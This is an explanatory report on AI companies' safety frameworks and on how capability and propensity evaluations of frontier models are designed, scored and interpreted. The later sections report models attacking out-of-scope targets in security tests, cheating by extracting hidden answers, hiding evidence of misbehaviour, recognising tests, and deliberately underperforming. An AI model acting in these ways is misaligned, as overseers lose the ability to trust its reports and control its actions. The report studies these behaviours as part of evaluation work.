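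*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) is the most detailed study of what companies commit to in their safety frameworks. It scores twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gives a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve for each criterion would have scored 54%.

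All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, and most companies used phrases like "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development. The gap between the best practice and the median was widest in governance, at 75% against 20%, where companies could borrow from other industries without waiting for new science.

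The percentages need careful interpretation because Stelling and colleagues scored documents. A company with careful habits scores badly if its document is thin, and a company that ignores its own well-written document still scores well. They checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that the scoring involved subjective judgement. One of the raters, Siméon Campos, also helped to devise the benchmark. These limitations don't weaken the finding about wording, which any reader can check against the frameworks. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* made a similar complaint about OpenAI's 2025 version. It judged the document clearly better than its predecessor, but found that the safeguards sections said so little about the required level of assurance that it "isn't much of a commitment".

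A company can change even a precise commitment. Anthropic's top score was for a policy that it replaced in February 2026. The old policy was one of eight that set conditions for halting development. The new one dropped the pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, and described the aim as avoiding a slowdown in development. A serious argument for such a condition is that if the most cautious company stops alone, less cautious ones set the pace and the danger arrives anyway. But competitors are usually close together at the frontier, so the condition removes the pause when commercial pressure to skip it is greatest.

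OpenAI's framework has a milder clause of the same kind. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions slow a race to the bottom, but companies could still gradually lower their requirements in response to one another.

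The law now gives some of these documents more force. California's SB 53 requires frameworks that cover thresholds, and a large developer that breaks its own framework faces fines of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains unclear what counts as a violation, and a phrase like "may consider" is hard to violate. It can also be unclear which document is legally binding. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal duties, while its Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach, including where that goes beyond the law. OpenAI says the two together describe its practices, but a court might not treat the halt clause as a legal promise.

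The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is more specific about the form thresholds must take. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Critical is the highest tier on OpenAI's scale, so a signatory using that scale for a model like Astra would have to add another.

### Who should set the threshold

The Astra case is also the best argument for leaving thresholds to companies. OpenAI introduced new controls within days of getting its test results, when nobody outside the company had those results. Developers know their unreleased models best, and they can replace an indicator that is no longer useful in weeks. By contrast, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal for government-set hazard levels, would give federal agencies six months just to publish the levels and a plan for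 using them. Six months before Astra's designation, OpenAI had only just released its first model treated as High for cyber.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, adds that good practice spreads. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi quotes him as saying that other companies take more interest in a safety practice once a few job candidates name it as their reason for choosing Anthropic. thezvi accepts that this happens but doubts that it justifies Anthropic staying in the race, which the company must do to set the example. The ratings only modestly support Amodei's argument, since the median framework scored a third of what existing good practice would have earned.

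The first argument for having governments set thresholds is that a company that sets its own decides how much risk other people must accept, and it profits from setting the threshold high. Koessler and colleagues therefore call regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds. A common threshold would also answer Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, at least among companies under the same law, because a rival whose model reached it would have to stop too. And it would let people compare models, since at the moment nobody can say whether a model that OpenAI rates High would reach CB-1 at Anthropic.

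Under the American proposal, the standards agency NIST, the national laboratories and the security and health agencies would set the levels together, with required safeguards for each level. The proposal follows the US government's categories for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Those hazards change slowly, whereas new tools or a better prompt can raise a model's abilities in an afternoon. The agencies, like everyone else, would also have to set the levels without knowing the relevant probabilities.

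US policy still relies mainly on the companies. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported in December that President Trump encourages "self-policing" and that the accord he signed with AI executives in September is voluntary. The companies no longer all support that approach, and Amodei has named five elements he thinks legislation should contain at a minimum.

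The five steps could be divided according to each side's strengths. Choosing the harm and deciding how much risk is tolerable are political judgements that a government can make without seeing a model. The indicator requires technical knowledge and frequent correction, so developers and outside evaluators are better placed to propose it, and a regulator should be able to reject a weak one. The law would also have to set the required response. Otherwise, a developer could comply with every threshold on paper and then change the consequences when a model reached one.

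## How a capability evaluation is run

Before comparing a test result with a threshold, a developer has to know whether the test measured the model's capability, its propensity (what it tends to do when nobody has asked for anything harmful) or the strength of its safeguards. Testers set up the model differently for each. To measure hacking capability, they switch off the safeguards and tell the model to break into a simulated network. To measure propensity, they give it a legitimate task and watch whether it attacks anything it should have left alone. To test the safeguards, they switch them back on and try to get help that the safeguards should block.

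Capability, protection against misuse and alignment are separate properties, so a model can do well on one and badly on another. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described stronger protections against harmful use to go with the model's Critical cyber rating. The launch announcement called Astra OpenAI's best-aligned model, meaning the one most inclined to do what its users intend. These claims could all be true because each concerns a different property.

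### From a threat to a set of tasks

An evaluation starts from a threat model, and the main choice is how much of the attacker's route to test. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, evaluated Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on a simulated company network it had built, called The Last Ones. The model started with access to the network, which had no defenders, and was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* therefore claims only that the model can attack small, weakly defended systems once somebody has given it access. A test that required the model to get in unnoticed might well have produced a lower score.

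The evaluators then choose the tasks. Most tests are of four kinds.

| Type of test | Cost | What success shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | Lowest; software can score hundreds of answers | The model knows facts and procedures | Whether anyone could act on the answers |
| Agent task | Moderate; each task needs a working environment, and AISI allows up to 50 million tokens per attempt on hard ones | The model can carry out a particular skill by itself | Combining skills in a long operation |
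| Simulated network attack (cyber range) | High; experts may spend months building one | The model can chain many steps together | Real users, and usually defenders |
| Human uplift trial | Usually highest; needs recruits, supervision and a comparison group | People do better with the model than without it | What the model can do alone |

A near-expert score on a question set does not show that a model is dangerous. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers, quotes scores on a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols, on which human experts scored 79% and OpenAI's o1-preview scored 73.1%. Neither figure shows whether a novice with the model could run the experiment. An uplift trial addresses this directly by giving some participants the model and others only ordinary resources, then setting both groups safe tasks that need similar skills. If 10% of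 unaided novices would finish a task and the model raises that to 30%, a trial would need about 60 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The developer may also release a better model before the trial finishes.

The choice of task also depends on whether the evaluators want to show that a model has an ability or that it lacks one. To show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, METR's template recommends testing it on easier tasks that are prerequisites for that ability. A model that cannot exploit a simple, known flaw after serious effort probably cannot attack a bank. A model that does exploit the flaw may still lack the dangerous ability, so the evaluators need a harder test.

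The Last Ones is a cyber range with 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over. It tests whether a model can sustain a long operation, which separate tasks do not test. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of AISI's expert-level agent tasks but completed all 32 steps of the range in only 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the range. An estimate takes less work than a human baseline, in which people actually do the task, but it is easier to get wrong. The skill of the comparison group also matters, since a model that beats a junior programmer may be far behind a specialist. METR relied on estimates when it compared what AI agents and people spend to speed up the training of a small language model. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR interviewed two experienced contributors and also had an AI model estimate the work.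 Both methods gave about 16 hours for each 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour. METR called the figure very uncertain. If the true human cost were half as much, the agents would look worse by comparison, even though their results were the same.

### Preparing the model and its surroundings

Developers keep training a model after they first show it to testers, so an evaluator has to record which version it used. According to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview a month after the first test, and it completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. METR's template would repeat a full evaluation after a fourfold increase in effective training compute (compute adjusted for better methods) and at least every six months, an interval that looks long given how Mythos Preview changed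 within a month.

The evaluator also needs a version of the model that will attempt the task, because mistaking a refusal for inability produces a false negative, meaning the test misses a real danger. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR (2026) the final model, a "railfree" version, and access to the model's written reasoning, which can help a tester tell whether the model is stuck or holding back.

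Elicitation often makes the largest difference to the results. In The Last Ones, the model works through an agent program that lets it reason, run a command, read the output and continue. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the model also has standard hacking tools and a method of condensing earlier work so that it can keep going. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit, so AISI expected a larger token budget to improve its results.

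A fixed token budget can therefore make a capable model look weak and distort comparisons between models. AISI ran some older models on this range only up to 10 million tokens. In its summary of later work, AISI reports that raising such limits changes both the measured capability and how fast the frontier appears to move. Under METR's template, testers eliciting a model's capabilities should try what a malicious actor with the model's weights might try, including further training on harmful tasks and teams of agents working together. Testers often lack the time to do this. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that AISI and another outside evaluator, Apollo, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

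Finally, the testers isolate the environment from real systems. They must decide whether to allow internet access, which a real attacker would have and which lets a model look things up, but which also lets it reach real targets. AISI later disclosed that in one of its tests, which became a security incident in July 2026, agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. However, a sealed simulation may lack features of a real network, and a model may recognise it as a test.

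### What ten runs can show

Language models do not behave identically every time, so evaluators repeat each task. A small number of runs gives only an imprecise estimate of the success rate. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 runs, an observed rate of 30%, but the 95% confidence interval extends from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, three or more successes would occur in about one in 40 such tests, and three or fewer would be equally rare if it were 65%.

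The interval is wide enough to make many rankings doubtful. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the range in 2 of 10 attempts, but that is no real evidence that it was worse than Mythos Preview. Even the improvement from 3 to 6 successes between versions of Mythos Preview could be luck. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, a gap of three or more successes, in either direction, would appear in about a quarter of comparisons. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of improvement because no model had completed it before.

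A result of zero is easy to overread. If a model's true success rate is p, the chance that it fails ten independent attempts is (1 − p)^10. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of ten failures comes from:

(1 − p)^10 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.26

Ten failures in a row are therefore compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence. An attacker may need far less than that. If each try succeeds 2% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries is:

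1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

Evaluators would need 149 runs without a success to rule out a 2% rate with the same confidence. The tokens would cost about $25,000 at $168 per run, the median for OpenAI's newest model on a later AISI range. A large developer can afford that, but each run can also take most of a day.

The 87% figure holds only if the tries are independent. A model that fails because it lacks a piece of knowledge may fail the same way all 100 times. If defenders notice the second attempt and close the gap, the attacker never gets the other 98. Evaluators should therefore read the transcripts to find out why attempts failed, and a regulator should ask how many tries the threat model allows. AISI has also released a tool that saves money by running more tests where uncertainty is high and stopping where the estimate is already precise.

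### Grading and the comparison with a threshold

Some results are simple to grade, since a model has either obtained a protected password record or it has not. The evaluator must still choose what to count. For The Last Ones, AISI reports both complete takeovers and the average number of steps completed, which was 22 of 32 for Mythos Preview and 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. The average gives more information from a small number of runs, but a company cares a great deal whether the attacker reached the last step.

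Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* uses both an average success rate and a count of challenges solved at least once. Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges in one set at least once. In another set, which uses real software and hardware without planted flaws, it succeeded 39% of the time on hard challenges and never on the most difficult tier. Counting challenges solved at least once suits a threat model in which attackers can retry, but the count rises with the number of attempts, so it means little unless the evaluator reports that number.

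Graders also have to decide what to do when a model gets the answer by exploiting the test. METR calls this cheating and found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated such attempts.

The last step is to compare the result with the threshold, and the evaluator must decide who bears the burden of proof when the result is inconclusive. If the threshold is a 20% success rate on The Last Ones, neither three successes in ten attempts nor zero would establish whether a model is above or below it. METR's template puts the burden on the developer, which must add safeguards or halt unless it has reasonably strong evidence that the model lacks the ability. OpenAI took a similar approach in August when it could not rule out that Astra was Critical.

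Some evaluations do not compare a model's results with a threshold. Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released, METR (2026) spent ten business days testing it on five tasks to find out whether it would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research. METR said the work was not meant to check compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

AISI's newest range is a closer match to a threshold. OpenAI lists two ways for a model to reach Critical, one of which is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building such a target, a simulated research company called Zero Energy, and expected no model released in 2026 to defeat it. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no planted route for the attacker to find.

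AISI published the results on 1 December. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The set-up gives more reason for doubt than chance does, since 12 successes in 12 runs put the true rate above about 74%. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the caveats, including a router error that let the models reach protected internal services from the start. AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation, and no security team was watching. The models still had to find their own way to the goal without login details, so the result supports the Critical rating, but it does not show that they could evade competent defenders.

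### METR's time horizon

A model's success rate on one set of tasks cannot show how it would do on easier or harder ones. METR's time horizon combines results from many tasks, measuring each task's difficulty by how long skilled people need to complete it. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that this time strongly predicted whether a model would succeed, with success rates near 100% on the shortest tasks.

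As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures, using the logarithm of human time. The curve can be written as:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

P(t) is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. k describes how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which the formula gives one half. The horizon refers to human working time, so a model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes to do a task that takes a person two hours.

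On METR's first set of tasks, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). These figures imply a k of about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5 would succeed about 90% of the time on a ten-minute task and about a quarter of the time on an eight-hour one.

The 50% and 80% horizons suit different decisions. If a rule required stronger safeguards at a one-hour horizon, GPT-5 would trigger it at 50% reliability but not at 80%. The 50% figure is more relevant to misuse, and may even understate the risk, because a criminal can discard failed attempts. With a one-in-four chance of success per try, five independent tries would produce at least one success about three-quarters of the time. The 80% figure is more useful for decisions that rely on the model doing its job, such as letting agents run research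 with little supervision, because somebody has to find and repair every failure.

The 80% horizon, however, is not measured separately. It comes from a fitted curve with only two adjustable numbers, which METR (2026) points out cannot fit easy and hard tasks separately. A model that improves on hard tasks can therefore get a lower 80% horizon, because the whole curve flattens. Horizons at higher reliability are even harder to measure. GPT-5's curve would put its 99% horizon at about 30 seconds, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a proper estimate would need many more tasks, all of them very short.

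The method also needs tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's suite, which left little evidence of where its ability ended. Its estimated horizon was 12 hours, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. With an interval that wide, a regulator could not have determined whether the model crossed a 24-hour threshold.

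A harder problem is that METR's tasks are mostly self-contained and easy to check. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons, especially at 80% success. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements, adding longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR staff judged none of the designs useful. A time horizon is therefore better evidence about work where success is obvious, such as exploiting software flaws, than about choosing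 what to research.

### Testing what a model tends to do

In a capability test, evaluators tell the model to attack, so the results cannot show whether it would attack unasked. AISI tested this in September 2026 by giving OpenAI models a simulated security exercise with limits on what they could target. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants harmful code in software that others rely on, against out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity to see how the models would behave without them.

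The instructions are the hardest part of such a test to get right. AISI rewrote them to state that only the listed, local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated that as approval. It might have completed fewer attacks if the reply had been a firm refusal. Counting completed attacks also mixes propensity with capability, because a weaker model may start an attack and fail.

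OpenAI's own test ranked the models in the opposite order. It gave them difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond the permitted targets. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. In another OpenAI simulation, Astra produced 34 serious warnings in 54,218 tasks, against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. At Astra's rate of about one warning in 1,600 tasks, a 100-task test would have had only a 6% chance of producing at least one.

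These results may be consistent, since a model can be more obedient in most work and more dangerous in one kind of situation. A propensity score therefore has little value without a description of the situation tested. A low average is also little reassurance, because a released model will encounter many situations that nobody tested. AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation of its result, because Astra may have behaved differently after noticing that the environment was artificial. AISI also found information from earlier incidents valuable for this kind of testing, but the problem of finding failures that no earlier model has shown remains unsolved.

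## How far evaluation results can be trusted

An evaluation can underestimate a model's capabilities, for instance if the testers left out a tool it needed, or overestimate them, for instance if the answers were in its training data. For a regulator, underestimating a model is usually more dangerous, since the model may then go into use without the safeguards it needs.

### Settings that hide an ability

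ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. Humans can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two best scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%, both published on the day the model launched.

The difference comes from the harness, the program that shows the model each new state of the game and passes back its move. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter and between 17.5% and 62.7% with the Standard harness. An evaluator who used only the Standard harness at low effort would have reported 17.5%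 for a model that scored 98% at the same effort with the other harness. The best result also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the company had found the problem five weeks earlier, when it turned on the same two features for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol then completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the public leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI investigated because the original score was puzzling for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics. Developers have more reason to investigate a disappointing score on a test of general intelligence than a low score on a test of weapons knowledge, which is convenient for them, so a missing setting in a weapons test could easily go unnoticed.

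ARC Prize now reports both results. It keeps the Standard harness because a common, minimal set-up allows a fair comparison between companies. That suits a leaderboard, but a regulator checking a capability threshold needs the higher figure, since customers can use the features that produced it. Testers can measure an elicitation gap only after someone has closed it, so a low score should come with an account of what they tried.

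### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks taken from real repairs to open-source software. The model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI created this version of SWE-bench in 2024, had three experts review each problem, and used such scores to track progress under its Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults. Most often, the hidden tests rejected correct work because they required a detail missing from the task description, such as a particular function name. The faulty tasks number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that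 solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and part of this apparent slowdown may have come from the faulty tasks.

Models had also been trained on some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning on one of them showed that it got the name required by the hidden tests from memorized release notes for the software. OpenAI then used another model to prompt GPT-5.2, a Claude model and a Gemini model, and each reproduced the original fix or exact details of some tasks. Because faulty tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, a model's overall score could be too high or too low. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which tracks results on the benchmark, now labels it "Flawed".

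OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. Some models also copied solutions from the projects' stored histories, and the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark for that reason, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

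The SWE-Bench Pro audit also measured how far evaluators agree, which is rarely done. Two groups examined 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, while software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. The two groups' views of what was wrong overlapped in 74% of cases. They differed most over tests that check too little, which the engineers picked as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. This is the fault that inflates scores, so a regulator who relied on the agents' review would have missed much of the inflation. Both groups examined only flagged tasks, so the benchmark may contain other broken ones.

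Thousands of people could inspect SWE-bench Verified, yet 18 months passed before OpenAI published its audit of the benchmark. OpenAI now favours privately written tasks, which are less likely to leak into training data. But fewer people can spot a broken task when it is private, and the same problem affects most tests for dangerous capabilities, which are kept private for good reasons.

### Scoring rules and ceilings

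Even with sound tasks, evaluators have to decide what counts as success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent program. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
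|---|---|---|
| Count it as a failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as a success | Over 270 hours | None stated |

Each treatment has a defect. Counting the attempts as failures understates Sol's ability, because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut. Counting them as successes credits it with work it never did, although breaking into a test environment is a relevant skill if the danger is hacking. Discarding them left METR without data for several of the long tasks it most needed, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. If a law required stronger safeguards at a horizon of 40 hours, Sol would be well below the threshold under METR's usual rule and above it under the other two.

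METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but the trend is weak evidence about a model that departs from it, and regulators commission tests partly to detect such models.

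The suite also had too few tasks longer than 16 hours for METR to trust estimates above that length. Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 illustrates the same limit on measurement, since even a far more capable model could score only 0.1 percentage points higher.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use, or worse if it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. In a capability test, it might exploit the set-up or deliberately underperform.

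One way to measure awareness is to count how often a model's written reasoning mentions being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported a rise from 2% to 20.6% in 2025. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites a rise from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, taken from the system card, the safety document Anthropic published with the model. The tests differed, so these figures are weak evidence of which model was more aware. They are also minimums, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

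Li and colleagues assembled 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and directly asked 12 models up to five questions about each transcript's origin. Their main measure is AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The results ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored highest among that company's models.

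The general rise appears at three companies, which makes it more certain than the ranking of individual models. Badly chosen questions lowered a model's AUROC by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between the best and worst models. The results also depended on which model had produced the real-use transcripts. Every judge rated those from Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use, and the producing model explained 11.25% of the variation in scores.

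A model with an AUROC of 0.89 can recognise tests when asked. Li and colleagues treat this score as an upper limit on what the model would notice unprompted, but that assumes the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked. More importantly, experiments on models' internals suggest that recognising a test can change how a model behaves. Several groups, including Anthropic in its April 2026 work on Claude Opus 4.7, altered the internal signals associated with awareness of being tested and found that safety-relevant behaviour changed. Outside evaluators can repeat these experiments only if they have access to the model's internals. Li and colleagues recommend that evaluators at least publish an awareness score beside each safety result.

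Good behaviour in a test is hard to interpret when the model knows it is being tested. METR found that Sol reasoned a good deal about its test environment, and OpenAI told METR of incidents in which the model tried to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that the faults were so obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse ones. It warned that a later model with far fewer visible faults might have learned to evade detection. Ten weeks later, OpenAI reported that Astra had never exceeded its permitted targets in a test where Sol often had.

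Astra may be better behaved, or it may only be better at recognising tests. The test cannot show which, and METR thinks nobody could settle such a question without deep access to the developer's internal systems. In AISI's simulation, Astra attacked forbidden targets more often than Sol. This is evidence against the idea that Astra behaves well whenever it suspects a test, and also against taking OpenAI's result at face value.

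### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. Most of the evidence that current models do this without being told to comes from scenarios that researchers designed to provoke it. A developer could also cause underperformance by accident, by trying to train a dangerous ability out of a model and only hiding it. In both cases, a capability evaluation would give a false negative.

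*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how well auditors can detect sandbagging, where a model hides an ability during tests. A red team prepared five models and trained two of them to sandbag in certain tests. The other three did not sandbag but could have odd habits, such as switching languages, that were meant to arouse suspicion. A second team of three or four people then had 160 hours of working time to find the sandbaggers. They missed one and wrongly flagged all three models that weren't sandbagging, so they classified only one of the five correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have averaged 2.5 correct answers. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the team got two right.

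Training was more useful for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. After training on a single correct answer from the test, every sandbagging model returned to full performance. Some honest models also improved, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. This matters less if a regulator's aim is to find out what a model can do, because the higher score is the useful one either way.

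The remedy requires at least one correct answer to the kind of task evaluators are worried about, because training on examples from other tests did not work. Taylor and colleagues also built both sandbaggers in the final game from one openly available model and trained them directly to sandbag. A model that developed sandbagging on its own might be easier to catch, because its written reasoning could reveal it, or harder, because it might resist the corrective training. Ten models, including those in a practice round, are also too few to establish a detection rate.

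*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explored a method that clinical psychologists use to detect faked impairments. A score well below chance on a multiple-choice test suggests that the person knows the right answers and is avoiding them. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing produces 25 correct answers on average, and 15 or fewer only about 1% of the time. The paper reports that small language models, when told to underperform, tended to favour answers in a particular position instead of avoiding the correct ones. A score well below chance would therefore be good evidence that a model is deliberately underperforming, but a poor score that is not far below chance does not rule it out.

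### Whether test scores predict harm

A test can be free of all these faults and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is meant to measure, and predictive validity is how well its results forecast what happens elsewhere. The best evidence on both comes from biology. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities (METR, 2026), but nobody knew then whether such a model would enable a novice to do the laboratory work.

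Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial to measure how much AI models help novices with laboratory biology. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a physical laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants received safety training and a short course on using AI, but no instructions for the experiments. The tasks modelled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, and the assessors did not know which group had made each sample.

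The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. In the group with AI, 4 of 77 participants (5.2%) succeeded, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group with internet access but no AI. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, and so few people succeeded that the trial could have missed a substantial benefit from AI. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. With a success rate of 6.6% in the group without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

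The AI group did better on measures of partial progress. More of its members than of the other group completed each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, and 68.8% of them succeeded at cell culture, against 55.3% of the others. An analysis added after the main results combined the trial's five tasks and estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI moderately reducing the chance of success and with AI more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%.

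The trial is good evidence that a near-expert score on a biology benchmark does not translate directly into novice success in the laboratory. It provides little evidence that the models were safe, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, and the participants never had to combine the steps into one project. The results therefore do not show how a real attempt would go. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate, partly because more practised users or better tools might achieve more.

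*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect with similar models on screen-based work. In the study, 57 novices worked on difficult biology questions and computing problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert comparison group. The two studies measured different outcomes, so 4.16 and 1.42 are not directly comparable. But both used mid-2025 models, so better models cannot explain the gap. The models also often did better alone than with a novice directing them. Novices may be poor at drawing out what a model can do, so an uplift trial with untrained users can underestimate what a practised user would achieve.

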